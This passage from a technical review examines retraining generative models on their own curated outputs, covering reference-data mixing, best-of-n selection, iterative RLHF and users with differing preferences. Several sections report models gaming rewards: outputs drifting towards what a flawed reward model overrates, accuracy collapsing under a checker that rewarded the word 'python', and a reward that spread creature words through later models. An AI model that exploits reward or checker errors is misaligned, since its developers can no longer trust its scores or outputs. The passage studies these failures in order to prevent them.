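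A service that shows four pictures therefore needs η below 25 per cent. The KL divergence is then at most 0.41 at η = 0.1 and at most 1.39 at η = 0.2. No output can become more than 1.5 times as common as in the reference data at η = 0.1, or more than 4 times as common at η = 0.2. If the reference data has ten equally common kinds of picture, no kind can exceed 15 per cent of the outputs at η = 0.1, or 40 per cent at η = 0.2.

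This bound is loose as well. In the two-type example, a model that produced only the better type would have a KL divergence of just 0.69, so a bound of 1.39 rules out nothing. The actual value at K = 4 and η = 0.2 is about 0.006. But the proof assumes very little about how the picks are made, so it also covers a developer who always keeps the highest-scoring of K outputs, although with K = 32 the condition requires η to be below about 3 per cent.

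### Experiments with mixed data

Ferbach and colleagues tested mixing on the same datasets they had used to test the loop without reference data. For the two-dimensional datasets, they trained on 5,000 real points and 5,000 picks in each round. The model came to produce more points in the favoured region but kept producing them elsewhere. The simulated users chose between pairs (K = 2), so the equal mix put η at exactly 1/K, just outside the range that the KL guarantee covers.

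The CIFAR-10 run used the classifier's confidence as the reward, and picked outputs made up one third of the data. Over 20 rounds, the proportions of the ten classes stayed roughly equal, whereas they had drifted far apart without real images. The average confidence rose at first and then levelled off, as the theory predicts. FID, the measure of distance from real images, stayed between about 4 and 5.5, whereas it rose to roughly 80 in the run without them. Recall, the measure of variety, hardly changed.

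The real images also limited the improvement in precision, the measure of realism. Precision rose by only about 0.01, compared with more than 0.1 when the model trained on picks alone. The two-type example had the same trade-off between reward and variety.

Neither the main text nor the appendix gives K for the CIFAR-10 runs, so readers can't tell whether the KL guarantee covers this one. At η = 1/3, the guarantee applies only if K was 2. Since the researchers kept one image in 20, K may have been 20, and the guarantee would then require η below 1/20. The run is evidence that mixing can work at η = 1/3, but it is not a test of the theorem.

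It also doesn't show why mixing worked, because there was again no control run with randomly chosen outputs. Real photographs dilute the effect of selection, and they separately counteract the damage from training a model on its own images.

Bertrand and colleagues present a similar comparison in slides. They retrained image generators 20 times without selection, on CIFAR-10 and on a set of small photographs of faces, and varied the generated share of the data from zero to one half. They conclude that the models don't collapse if there is enough real data, but don't improve without selection. No comparable series of runs varies η with selection, so the shape of the trade-off in real image models is unknown.

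There is a theoretical reason to expect this difference. Without selection, retraining does not change a model that already fits the real data as well as it can, and Ferbach and colleagues prove that a model starting near that point converges to it. An earlier proof required generated data to be less than one third of the total, but theirs allows any fraction, provided that the best achievable model is close enough to the real data. With selection, retraining shifts even a model that matches the real data exactly, unless users like everything in the data equally, so a developer can at most hope that the model settles near the real data.

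### Small errors in the reward

Zhao and colleagues study two questions that neither guarantee answers, namely whether a mixed loop converges and what happens if the reward is slightly wrong. They consider four cases, with or without reference data and with K finite or unlimited.

| | Finite K | Unlimited K |
|---|---|---|
| No reference data | Settles on the first model's top-reward outputs; unstable | Settles on the first model's top-reward outputs; unstable |
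| With reference data | Settles and is stable if η is below 1/K; unknown otherwise | Settles according to the formula above and is stable, for any η below 1 |

The last case holds only if the reference data gives positive probability to outputs with the top reward, even when the reward is slightly wrong. Otherwise, the loop needs a minimum amount of reference data.

"Unstable" means that an arbitrarily small error in the reward can change the final model completely. Suppose a model produces oil paintings and watercolours equally often, and users prefer oil paintings by a reward gap of 0.01. Without reference data, the loop converges to a model that produces only oil paintings. But if the picks reflect a reward that is slightly more than 0.005 too low for oil paintings and too high for watercolours, the loop converges to a model that produces only watercolours.

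The theorem describes the long run, and errors this small take many rounds to have much effect. At large K, a gap of 0.01 takes about 460 rounds to bring one type from 50 to 99 per cent. After ten rounds, the share of oil paintings would be 52.5 per cent with the correct reward and 47.5 per cent with the gap reversed. Larger errors matter much sooner. If the true gap is 0.5 and the picks reverse it, the wrong type makes up over 99 per cent of outputs after ten rounds.

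Reference data limits the damage, and how much depends on η. The next table shows the final share of oil paintings at large K when the gap is 0.01 in their favour, and when an error reverses that gap.

| η | Correct reward | Reversed gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.2% | 49.8% |
| 0.9 | 52.2% | 47.8% |
| 0.99 | 71% | 29% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

A loop at η = 0.99 is stable by the theorem's definition, since a small enough error has a small effect, but a developer would still find it very sensitive. For small gaps, the shift away from the reference mixture is roughly proportional to η/(1 − η), which is 1 at η = 0.5, 9 at 0.9 and 99 at 0.99.

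The table also shows that this stability makes the loop less responsive to genuine preferences. At η = 0.5, the loop barely reacts to either the reversed gap or the correct one, because mixing weakens the effect of small genuine preferences as well as small errors.

For finite K, Zhao and colleagues give an explicit limit. They measure the distance between two models as the share of one model's outputs that would have to change to match the other. If the reward is wrong by at most e for every output, and η is below 1/K, the distance between the resulting model and the correct one is never more than

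e × Kη / (4 × (1 − Kη)),

however many rounds the developer runs. With K = 4 and an error of 0.1, this is 1.7 percentage points at η = 0.1, 10 points at η = 0.2 and 60 points at η = 0.24.

Under the same condition, each round multiplies the distance to the final model by at most Kη. At K = 4 and η = 0.1, the distance falls to about 1 per cent of its initial value within five rounds. This holds for any starting model, so the effect of one bad round fades if the later rounds are sound. An error in the reference data persists because it is reintroduced every round.

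The loop's behavior when K is finite and η is 1/K or more is an open problem. The 1/K threshold may come from the method of proof. It gets stricter as K grows, yet with unlimited K the loop settles for every η below 1. In the two-type example, the share of the better type rises steadily to a limit for every K and η, with no sudden change at 1/K. Zhao and colleagues ask whether their condition is sharp.

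They call a loop "superaligned" if it improves on the starting reward and is stable under small errors. The word usually refers to controlling AI systems more capable than people, and this property is much weaker. Even a tiny improvement is enough to meet it, and it doesn't guarantee stability under errors that are large for a few outputs, which someone trying to manipulate the model might aim for.

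### Setting η in practice

A developer who wants the proven guarantees must keep η below 1/K, and at K = 4 this gives up most of the benefit. In the two-type example, η = 0.2 raises the better type's share only from 50 to 56 per cent. Values between about 0.3 and 0.75 look more useful, though they rest on the large-K theory, simple calculations and one CIFAR-10 run at the bottom of that range. Above 0.9, each further increase adds little reward in the two-type example and makes the model much more sensitive to errors.

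Because the floor is 1 − η, a developer who can't accept any kind of output becoming less than half as common as in the reference data should set η to 0.5 or lower. A lower η is also safer when the reward comes from a few noisy choices, because it reduces the effect of errors. Clear and consistent preferences justify a higher η.

The developer also has to keep η at the chosen value. With 100,000 reference examples and 100,000 user picks per round, pooling all the data gives an η of 0.5. If the service grows and users make 900,000 picks per round, pooling raises η to 0.9 without anyone deciding to change it. The developer can prevent this by sampling the two sources in fixed proportions or by weighting them in training.

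For a model that answers prompts, the overall share of reference data can be misleading. Zhao and colleagues note that their results apply to each prompt separately, with reference outputs for that prompt. Suppose half of all training data is reference data, but all of it consists of landscapes. Requests for portraits then have no reference data of their own, so η is effectively 1 for them, except to the extent that the network applies what it learned from landscapes. The developer can generate and save reference outputs from the first model for any prompt. Real data is harder to get but doesn't repeat the first model's mistakes.

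Selecting with several reward functions, as Falahati and colleagues propose, can also limit collapse without any real data, as can stopping after a few rounds. One round without reference data brings the better type to 80 per cent at large K, which is more than a loop at η = 0.5 ever reaches. Stopping works for a single training project, but a service that retrains on its users' picks with every release has no natural last round, so it needs reference data or some other lasting limit. If preferences change over time, the reference data may have to change too.

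## Using a learned reward model to pick the samples

Errors in the picks matter more when a reward model makes them, because it can repeat the same error in every pick for many rounds. Developers accept this risk because human judgement is slow and expensive. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) describes collecting new human labels between rounds as effective but expensive and slow. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* kept about 1 million examples after automatic checks. A person who spent 30 seconds on each would need more than 8,000 hours, without looking at any rejected attempts.

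A reward model needs labels for only a small sample of outputs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used labels on 1,000 prompts per round to train a reward model, which then scored everything the generator produced over 6,000 training steps.

### Fitting the reward model

If s(x) is the reward model's score for an output, the training penalty for one preference label, known as the Bradley-Terry loss, is

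loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(s(chosen) − s(rejected))))).

Each label pulls the two scores apart with a force equal to one minus the probability that the reward model assigned to the person's actual choice. If that probability was 0.75, the force is 0.25. If it was 0.25, the force is 0.75, which is three times as strong.

If 75 of 100 people prefer output A to output B, the loss is lowest when A scores 1.1 higher, because the Bradley-Terry model then gives A a 75 per cent chance of being preferred. If all 100 prefer A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so developers stop training early or penalise large parameters. The loss depends only on score gaps between outputs for the same prompt, so it doesn't determine whether a score of 2 on one prompt is better than a score of 1 on another. This is a reason to rank outputs within each prompt.

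Small errors in the reward model are hard to detect from preference labels. If the model scores one of two equally good kinds of output 0.1 too high, it predicts that people will choose that kind 52.5 per cent of the time instead of 50. Detecting this difference at two standard errors takes about 1,600 labels that directly compare the two kinds.

### Best-of-n selection

Dong and colleagues' method scores K answers with a reward model and fine-tunes on only the highest-scoring one. Researchers call this best-of-n selection, where n equals K.

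*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves an upper limit on how far the selected answers can move from the generator's own distribution:

KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

The divergence is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 for n = 16, where a nat is the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. The formula is exact when no two answers tie. In that case, an answer that scores above a fraction u of the generator's answers becomes n × u^(n−1) times as common, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives the formula. Ties make the divergence smaller. For example, best-of-4 gives 0.46 nats for a generator that produces two types equally often.

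If the generator learns the selected answers perfectly and the reward model stays fixed, two rounds of best-of-4 are equivalent to one round of best-of-16. Ten rounds are equivalent to choosing the best of about a million answers from the first generator, which limits the KL divergence from that generator to 12.9 nats. This limit applies to the distribution of selected answers, so fine-tuning can move a real network further.

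The top-scoring answer tends to be one that the reward model overrates. Suppose true rewards and scoring errors are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. Choosing the top-scoring of 16 answers then improves the true reward by 1.25 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.77 for a perfect reward model. Selection still helps a good deal, but half of the improvement in the score is error.

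Averaging several reward models cancels some of the errors they don't share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that this reduces but does not eliminate reward hacking, in which poor outputs get high scores. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which cites that result, proposes scoring outputs more pessimistically without changing the reward model.

Selection doesn't always encourage reward hacking. In *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026), a selector model chose among an agent's possible actions. A judge found reward hacking in 17 of 2,300 successful attempts, and no setting's rate differed significantly from its baseline without selection. However, the experiment involved no retraining on the selected actions, so errors could not build up over rounds.

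### How a small error compounds

Suppose a fixed reward model adds 0.1 too much reward to outputs with a harmless feature, such as a particular phrase. With Bradley-Terry choice, large K and no reference data, each round multiplies the odds of that feature by e^0.1, or about 1.105. The odds are 2.7 times as high after 10 rounds and about 150 times as high after 50. A phrase that starts in 1 per cent of outputs therefore appears in 2.7 per cent after 10 rounds and 60 per cent after 50.

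Reference data limits this growth. If the phrase also appears in 1 per cent of the reference data, its share settles at about 1.1 per cent when the curated share η is 0.5, and at about 7.6 per cent when η is 0.9.

Best-of-n can amplify the error much faster, because it picks the highest-scoring answer however small the gap. If all answers otherwise score the same, best-of-4 raises the share of outputs containing the phrase from 1 per cent to 92 per cent in four rounds. This is an extreme case, because other differences between real answers usually change the score by more than 0.1.

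OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a real reward that favoured a harmless feature. Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures more and more often, and use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward intended to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward scored outputs with creature words higher than outputs for the same problem without them.

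The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT responses but 66.7 per cent of the goblin mentions. During training, mentions also rose in outputs without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI found many creature words in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and describes a feedback loop in which rewarded outputs become training examples for later models. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training when the company found the cause. The process also included reinforcement learning, so the case doesn't show how much of the increase came from reusing outputs as training data.

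### How accurate a selector must be

For tasks with right and wrong answers, the required accuracy depends on two rates: the probability R that the selector keeps a right answer, and the probability W that it keeps a wrong one. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied one round of selection, followed by training a new model on what was kept. They proved, for simple linear classifiers with unlimited data, that the new model is perfectly accurate if the generator's error rate is below

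p* = 1 / (1 + W/R),

and perfectly inaccurate if it is above. This is the point at which right and wrong answers are equally common in the kept data. Without selection, p* is 50 per cent. A selector that keeps 90 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones raises it to 75 per cent.

Feng and colleagues then tested selection on a model that computed eigenvalues, numbers that characterise a matrix. The model's answers were within 1 per cent of the truth for 20 per cent of matrices. When it generated 50 candidates per matrix, at least one was right for 60 per cent of them, but the candidate with the highest probability under the model was right for only 19 per cent. The model therefore often generated a right answer without ranking it first. A new model trained on 10 million unselected answers was less accurate than the generator, while training on perfectly selected answers nearly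 doubled the accuracy.

Selection began to beat the generator at a p* of about 0.65, where it kept all the right answers and about 54 per cent of the wrong ones. Only a fifth of the generated answers were right, so only about a third of the kept ones were. Under the linear theorem, most of the kept answers would have to be right. A minority may have been enough here because wrong eigenvalues can differ from one another, whereas wrong answers to a two-way choice are all the same.

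In a second experiment, on summarizing news, Llama-3 wrote better summaries than Llama-2, but using it to select among Llama-2's summaries worked about as well as picking at random. When Llama-2 selected from its own summaries, the retrained model outperformed the generator. Feng and colleagues found that p* predicted these results better than the quality of the selector's own summaries did, so a developer can assess a selector before training by estimating p* on a labelled sample.

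Repeated rounds can work with an even less accurate reward model if the generative model learns the kept answers perfectly. Each round then multiplies the odds of a right answer by R/W, where R and W are the shares of right and wrong answers that the reward model keeps, so the share of right answers rises whenever R is greater than W. If R is 90 per cent and W is 30 per cent, a model that starts at 20 per cent right reaches 43 per cent after one round, 69 after two and 87 after three.

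Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived the same threshold for reinforcement learning with an unreliable checker. If J, defined as R − W, is positive, wrong answers die out and the checker's errors only slow this down. Wrong answers take over if J is negative. Experiments with a 3-billion-parameter model on programming tasks, with artificial errors in the rewards, reproduced the change at J = 0.

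These results assume that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. Suppose instead that right answers pass 90 per cent of the time, but one rare kind of wrong answer always passes. In a curation loop, the ratio of that kind to right answers grows by 11 per cent every round, however low W is on average. If it starts at one for every 500 right answers, it outnumbers them after 59 rounds.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies, mainly of reinforcement learning, and concluded that the structure of a checker's errors matters more than their rate. Random errors mostly slowed learning but sometimes also lowered the final accuracy. Errors that a model could learn to trigger did more damage. In one experiment, a checker wrongly rewarded answers that contained "python", and accuracy fell to 0.6 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent under a correct checker. The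 model did not learn to exploit a similar trigger that worked only half the time.

The selector's accuracy can also change as the generator improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weaker generator but only 17 per cent from a stronger one. If the checker kept 90 per cent of right answers from both generators, R/W would fall from 2.8 to 1.08. A developer who measured accuracy only at the start would overestimate the benefit of later rounds.

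*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered study, gives more reassuring evidence about checkers in actual use. It trained three families of models against software tests that accept some wrong programs. Wrong programs that passed did not become more common in any family, and they became rarer in one. Even so, nearly half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. A checker can therefore be accurate enough to avoid collapse and still reinforce some errors.

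For agents, selecting parts of an attempt can work better than accepting or rejecting all of it. Slinko and colleagues used a language model to identify mistaken steps in failed programming attempts, then trained an agent on the remaining steps. This raised the share of tasks the agent solved by 3.7 per cent, compared with 2.4 per cent from discarding failed attempts.

### Why retraining the reward model can fail

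Retraining an outdated reward model on labels for the generator's new outputs can bring it up to date. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows that this can fail because the generator also determines which outputs the reward model learns from.

The reward model's score is the true reward plus an error, and training the generator on these scores increases both. The generator therefore moves towards outputs that the reward model overrates, which are often unlike the data it was trained on. New labels correct some of these scores, but by then the generator's outputs have changed, and training can move it towards another kind of overrated output. Gauthier and colleagues call the resulting failure alignment collapse.

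They analyse the process as a game in which the generator moves first and the reward model responds. A small change to the generator affects its future score in two ways:

total effect = effect with the reward model fixed + effect through the reward model's next update.

Standard training uses only the first part. The missing second part, the parameter-steering term, can be calculated for each output: estimate how training on that output would change the reward model's parameters, then how that change would affect the average score of the generator's outputs. Adding the term gives an effective reward:

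effective reward of x = score of x + change in average score from training the reward model on x.

Honest labels lower the score of an overrated output, so looking ahead usually makes that output less attractive. This is not guaranteed, because the exact term favours anything that raises later scores, including undeserved scores for other outputs. Deliberately flipped labels could also reverse the correction.

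The practical method, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), considers only how training on an output changes that output's own score. In the simplest version,

corrected score = score − γ × (score − true reward) × sensitivity.

Sensitivity measures how strongly the output's score responds to changes in the reward model's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the correction. The correction lowers the scores of overrated outputs and raises those of underrated ones. For preference labels, the method replaces the scoring error with the reward model's overconfidence that one output will beat another.

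This "relaxed" version requires the true reward, which a developer doesn't have. The "lookahead" version estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If the update lowered an output's score, the earlier score was probably too high. In the language-model experiment, the estimate had the correct sign for about 93 per cent of candidates.

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the relaxed version in artificial settings where they knew the true reward. In one, an output was a list of 50 numbers, only three of which affected the true reward. The true reward peaked at a particular point, so the linear reward model couldn't represent it. Standard training increasingly used the 47 irrelevant numbers to raise the reward model's score, while the true reward fell. With FPO, the output came close to the peak.

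In the other setting, the reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. Across five random seeds, standard training first moved towards the best output and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. Simpler changes also helped standard training. Enlarging the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, and keeping every past training example brought the output close to the best point, but keeping only the latest 500 did not reliably help.

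The language-model experiment fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, using best-of-8 selection over 500 prompts. A fixed copy of the model supplied the simulated human preferences. A separate model, Qwen3.5-9B, then compared answers to 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

| Comparison | Wins for first | Wins for second | Ties | First's win rate without ties |
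|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO vs standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.22% |
| Lookahead FPO vs standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.63% |
| Relaxed FPO vs lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.78% |

The relaxed version's clear win shows the value of correcting scores with the preference source, but standard selection had no access to that information. A developer who could consult the true reward for every candidate could select by it directly. The lookahead result is more relevant in practice but much weaker. Its reported one-sided p-value is 0.029, a two-sided test would give about 0.057, and each method had only one training run.

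Another limitation is that the simulated preferences were based on the probability the fixed Llama model assigned to each answer, so they favoured familiar wording rather than truth. Relaxed FPO also avoided some falsehoods by declining to answer, for example when asked what percentage of the brain people use. General knowledge scores were about the same for all three models. The experiment suggests that FPO can help, but it doesn't establish that standard training made the model worse, because it didn't include the starting model in the comparisons.

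### When to refresh the labels and when to stop

Wolf and colleagues tested the usual remedies over four rounds of RLHF, using a 410-million-parameter generator, small reward models, and a much larger reward model standing in for human judges. After the first round, the generator's true reward became negative when training pushed it more than about 200 nats of KL divergence from its starting point, far more than a few ideal rounds of best-of-n would produce. Retraining the reward model prevented this failure and narrowed the gap between its scores and the true reward.

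Keeping the labels from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones or a fixed-size sample. Restarting the generator from its original version each time was also safest. When the researchers instead continued from the latest generator, it failed to recover after exploiting the reward model too heavily. These results match Gauthier and colleagues' finding, in an artificial setting, that keeping all the data helps. They also show that alignment collapse isn't inevitable when a developer retrains the reward model.

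A developer should refresh the labels when the reward model becomes less accurate on current outputs, even if it still performs well on old ones. Checking this requires a new set of human comparisons each round, kept out of training until the check is done. The labels are also worth refreshing before small errors build up, because at large K without reference data, an undetected error of 0.1 raises a feature's odds by about half in four rounds. After a refresh, the safest choice on current evidence is to train the reward model on all the labels and restart the generator from its original version.

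More rounds don't help once the selector's own bias becomes the main error. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* that, for linear regression, filtered retraining converges on the selector's belief about the answer, given enough data in later rounds. A stricter selector speeds up convergence but doesn't change where the model ends up. For example, suppose the model starts 1.0 above the true value, the selector's belief is 0.2 below it, and each round closes 30 per cent of the gap between them. The model is almost exactly right after five rounds, but further rounds move it towards 0.2 below the true value.

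Yi and colleagues observed both the early gains and the levelling off in their experiments. An image generator started with 500 real pictures of handwritten digits and was retrained for 40 rounds on the 10 per cent of its outputs that a selector rated most realistic. Its best FID, for which lower is better, was 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a model trained on 60,000 real pictures. The strongest selector was trained on all 60,000, so the improvement drew on information the generator lacked. With weaker selectors, progress stopped earlier or reversed. In a 15-round test on news summaries, the researchers selected outputs by similarity to human-written summaries, and quality again rose before levelling off.

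The developer should stop retraining when people no longer prefer the new version to the previous one, even if the reward model's scores are still rising. With about 400 comparisons, a 55 per cent win rate is two standard errors above an even split. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, most methods gained little after three rounds, though larger models may differ. If people start to prefer the previous version, the developer should return to it or to the original model, because further training may not undo the damage.

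## Curating for users who disagree

A new version that wins 55 per cent of comparisons with the old one may be slightly better for everyone, or better for 55 per cent of users and worse for the rest. If users disagree in this way, the developer's two main options are to fit one reward to everyone's choices or to keep a separate reward for each group and alternate between them when selecting training data.

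Suppose 60 per cent of picks come from people who prefer oil paintings to watercolours with a reward ratio of 4, and 40 per cent from people who prefer watercolours by the same ratio. Shown one of each, users pick the oil painting 56 per cent of the time. A single reward model trained on these choices learns a reward ratio of 1.27 in favour of oil paintings. If K is large, the first model produces both types equally often and the loop has no reference data, oil paintings make up 92 per cent of outputs after 10 rounds and 99 per cent after 20. If selection alternates between the two groups instead, the share of oil paintings settles at 67 per cent.

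*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) gives a similar example, in which 60 per cent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer caveats. A model trained on the average learns to give direct answers. The losses can also fall repeatedly on the same people, because someone in the minority on formality, detail and style gets a model that suits them on none of the three.

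A single reward doesn't always favour the majority either. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that maximising a Bradley-Terry reward without a KL penalty selects the output with the highest Borda score, which counts how many alternatives each person ranks below it. If 60 per cent of people rank three outputs A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A, then B averages 1.4 points and A only 1.2, although most people prefer A to B. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) treats fitting one reward to many annotators as a way of aggregating their preferences that can contradict a majority.

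Alternating between groups comes close to a voting rule called random dictatorship, in which each output's probability equals the share of people who rank it first. Kim and colleagues show that no algorithm can implement this rule from pairwise preference labels alone, because different populations can produce identical labels. If half of users rank the outputs A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every comparison splits evenly. The same happens if half rank them B, A, C and half rank them C, A, B, but then half the users rank B first and none rank A first.

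A developer who wants separate rewards therefore has to record who gave each label. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses such records to fit a few basic reward functions to everyone's labels and a separate weighting of those functions for each annotator. Sorting people into groups is less flexible, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) warns that real users may not form stable, coherent groups.

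None of this is necessary when users' picks go straight into the training set. Each pick reflects the taste of the person who made it, so the loop automatically alternates between tastes in proportion to how many picks each group makes, and heavy users have more influence than occasional ones.

### How alternating selection settles

Falahati and colleagues analysed this kind of loop in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. Each pick follows reward r1 with probability q and reward r2 otherwise, with Bradley-Terry choice among K outputs in both cases. The selection weight of an output is the average of its weights under the two rewards:

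new p(x) = old p(x) × (q × H1(x) + (1 − q) × H2(x)).

As before, each weight at large K is exp(reward) divided by its average over the model's outputs. Each group has its own average, which protects the minority. Suppose watercolours fell to 5 per cent of outputs in the example. People who prefer them would still make 40 per cent of the picks and would concentrate those picks on the few watercolours available, so their weight for watercolours would be 3.48. The other group's weight would be 0.26. The average, weighted by each group's share of the picks, is 1.55, so watercolours would become 55 per cent more common in the next round.

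*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* also lets users differ, but does so by adding independent random variation to the reward of each output shown. Liking one watercolour then makes a user no more likely to prefer the next, so no group of users consistently favours watercolours. Without reference data, the loop still converges on the outputs with the highest average of exp(reward).

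Falahati and colleagues define two regions of good outputs, one containing everything within a small margin ε of the highest r1 and the other everything within ε of the highest r2. They assume that the regions don't overlap and that the first model produces some outputs in each. Leakage is the support that one group's picks give to the other group's region, as when someone who prefers oil paintings picks a watercolour. If r1 differs by Δ1 between the regions, the leakage factor is

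κ1 = exp(−(Δ1 − 2ε)),

and κ2 is the equivalent for the second group. If rewards are constant within each region, the leakage factor is simply 1 divided by the reward ratio. Once outputs outside both regions have disappeared, the final share a of the first region satisfies

(q − κ1) / (1 − κ1) ≤ a ≤ q / (1 − κ2),

except that it can't go below 0 or above 1. If q lies between κ1 and 1 − κ2, both regions survive.

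The lower bound comes from counting only the picks made under r1. At least a fraction a/(a + κ1(1 − a)) of them fall in the first region, so a settled share a must be at least q times that fraction. Dividing by a and rearranging gives the lower bound. The same argument for the second region gives the upper bound. As the regions move apart, leakage approaches zero and both bounds approach q, because each group then picks only from its own region.

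If both groups have the same leakage factor κ and rewards are constant within regions, the update formula gives the exact final share, (q − (1 − q)κ)/(1 − κ). The results for a group that makes 60 per cent of the picks are as follows.

| Reward ratio | Lower bound | Actual share | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| 4 | 47% | 67% | 80% |
| 20 | 58% | 61% | 63% |
| 100 | 60% | 60% | 61% |

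Leakage favours the larger group. At a reward ratio of 1.5 or less, the 40 per cent minority loses its region altogether.

A small K also hurts the minority. Selection can make an output at most K times as common in each round. Without leakage, a group that makes fewer than 1/K of the picks therefore can't stop its favourites from dying out. The next table, calculated from the same update formula, gives the share of picks a group needs for its favourites to recover once they have become rare.

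| K | Reward ratio 4 | Reward ratio 100 | No leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 35% | 25% | 25% |
| 16 | 24% | 7% | 6% |
| Large | 20% | 1% | 0% |

If users choose between two pictures at a time and both groups' preferences are equally strong, the model eventually produces only what the majority prefers. With four pictures to choose from and a reward ratio of 4, even a group that makes 30 per cent of the picks loses its favourites. Retraining partly on reference data would keep those favourites from disappearing completely.

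### The bargaining interpretation

Falahati and colleagues interpret the final mixture as a weighted Nash bargaining solution. In Nash bargaining, each side has a fallback that it gets if the two sides fail to agree. The solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. The weighted version raises each gain to a power that represents that side's bargaining strength.

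Here, each group's fallback is a model that produces only the other group's favourites. If a share α of outputs comes from the first region, the groups gain α × Δ1 and (1 − α) × Δ2, where Δ1 and Δ2 are the differences in average reward between the regions. The weighted product is

(α × Δ1)^q × ((1 − α) × Δ2)^(1 − q).

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives q/α = (1 − q)/(1 − α), so the best α is q. This matches the share the loop reaches when leakage vanishes. Δ1 and Δ2 don't affect the answer, so a very strong preference gives a group no larger a share than a moderately strong one would.

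However, the theorem compares only mixtures of the two groups' favourites and leaves out compromises, which might suit both groups better. Falahati and colleagues assume that every output outside the two regions becomes less likely in every round, and say that any output that doesn't must count as a further region.

This assumption is demanding. Let f1 and f2 be the compromise's exp(reward) as a fraction of the value for each group's favourites. Once the loop has settled on two regions with equal leakage κ, the update formula implies that a rare compromise gains ground if

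f1 + f2 > 1 + κ,

whatever the value of q. With little leakage, a compromise passes if both fractions are clearly above one half, which means that each group would choose it over a favourite more than one time in three. A medium-length answer could easily do that among users who mildly prefer short or long ones. It could then replace both regions, and the model would lose variety because everyone found the same answer acceptable.

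The loop can also discard a compromise that both groups would prefer to the mixture it produces. Suppose the groups are equal in size, their reward ratios are 100, and f1 and f2 are both 0.4. The compromise dies out because f1 + f2 is 0.8, which is less than 1.01. Its reward is 0.9 below each group's maximum, whereas an equal mixture of favourites averages 2.3 below. Measured from the fallbacks, each group would gain 3.7 from the compromise and 2.3 from the mixture. The loop's mixture is therefore not the Nash solution over all possible outputs.

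The assumption also tends to fail in early rounds. While most outputs are poor, a decent compromise is better than average for both groups, so compromises become more common. Outputs in the two regions may still dominate later, but the proof that outputs outside them disappear applies only once compromises start to become less common.

### Experiments with several rewards

Falahati and colleagues first used two-dimensional points, with rewards that fell with the square of the distance from two centres. In each of 50 rounds, the loop made 500 picks with K set to 100. Alternating selection kept points near both centres, in proportions close to q, while a single reward produced one narrow cluster. The researchers fitted two bell curves to the picks from the tenth round onwards, so the model could not represent a third region of compromises.

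When the centres were less than about 2 apart, the two clusters merged into a compromise. The update formula gives a threshold of about 1.4 for unscaled rewards, which roughly agrees with this result. In a separate calculation with unlimited K, the final share typically differed from q by 13 percentage points when the centres were 1 apart, but by less than 1 point when they were 2 apart.

The image experiments used the CIFAR-10 set-up of Ferbach and colleagues and ran for 25 rounds. Each reward favoured one of the ten classes, and the loop used all rewards equally often. Class entropy measures how evenly the images are spread over the classes, from 0 for a single class to 2.30 for an even spread.

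| Number of rewards | FID (lower is better) | Class entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100.0 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 77.6 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 64.2 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 44.5 | 1.67 |
| 5 | 35.9 | 1.69 |

Using more rewards preserved more variety. But even with five rewards, FID was far above the 4 to 5.5 that Ferbach and colleagues measured in a run that mixed in real images and used a different reward.

The results with unequal groups contradict the prediction that each region's share stays near its group's share of the picks. With two rewards and q at 0.3, class entropy was only 0.036, which means that one class made up over 99 per cent of the images. If the smaller group's class had kept 30 per cent, entropy would have been at least 0.61. At q = 0.2 the entropy was 0.113, where the theory implies at least 0.50. Falahati and colleagues describe this as partial collapse towards the dominant preference. A small K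 could have caused it, as could imperfect training on a limited number of picks. Their separate test of K started at 16, so it doesn't show whether a smaller K was the cause.

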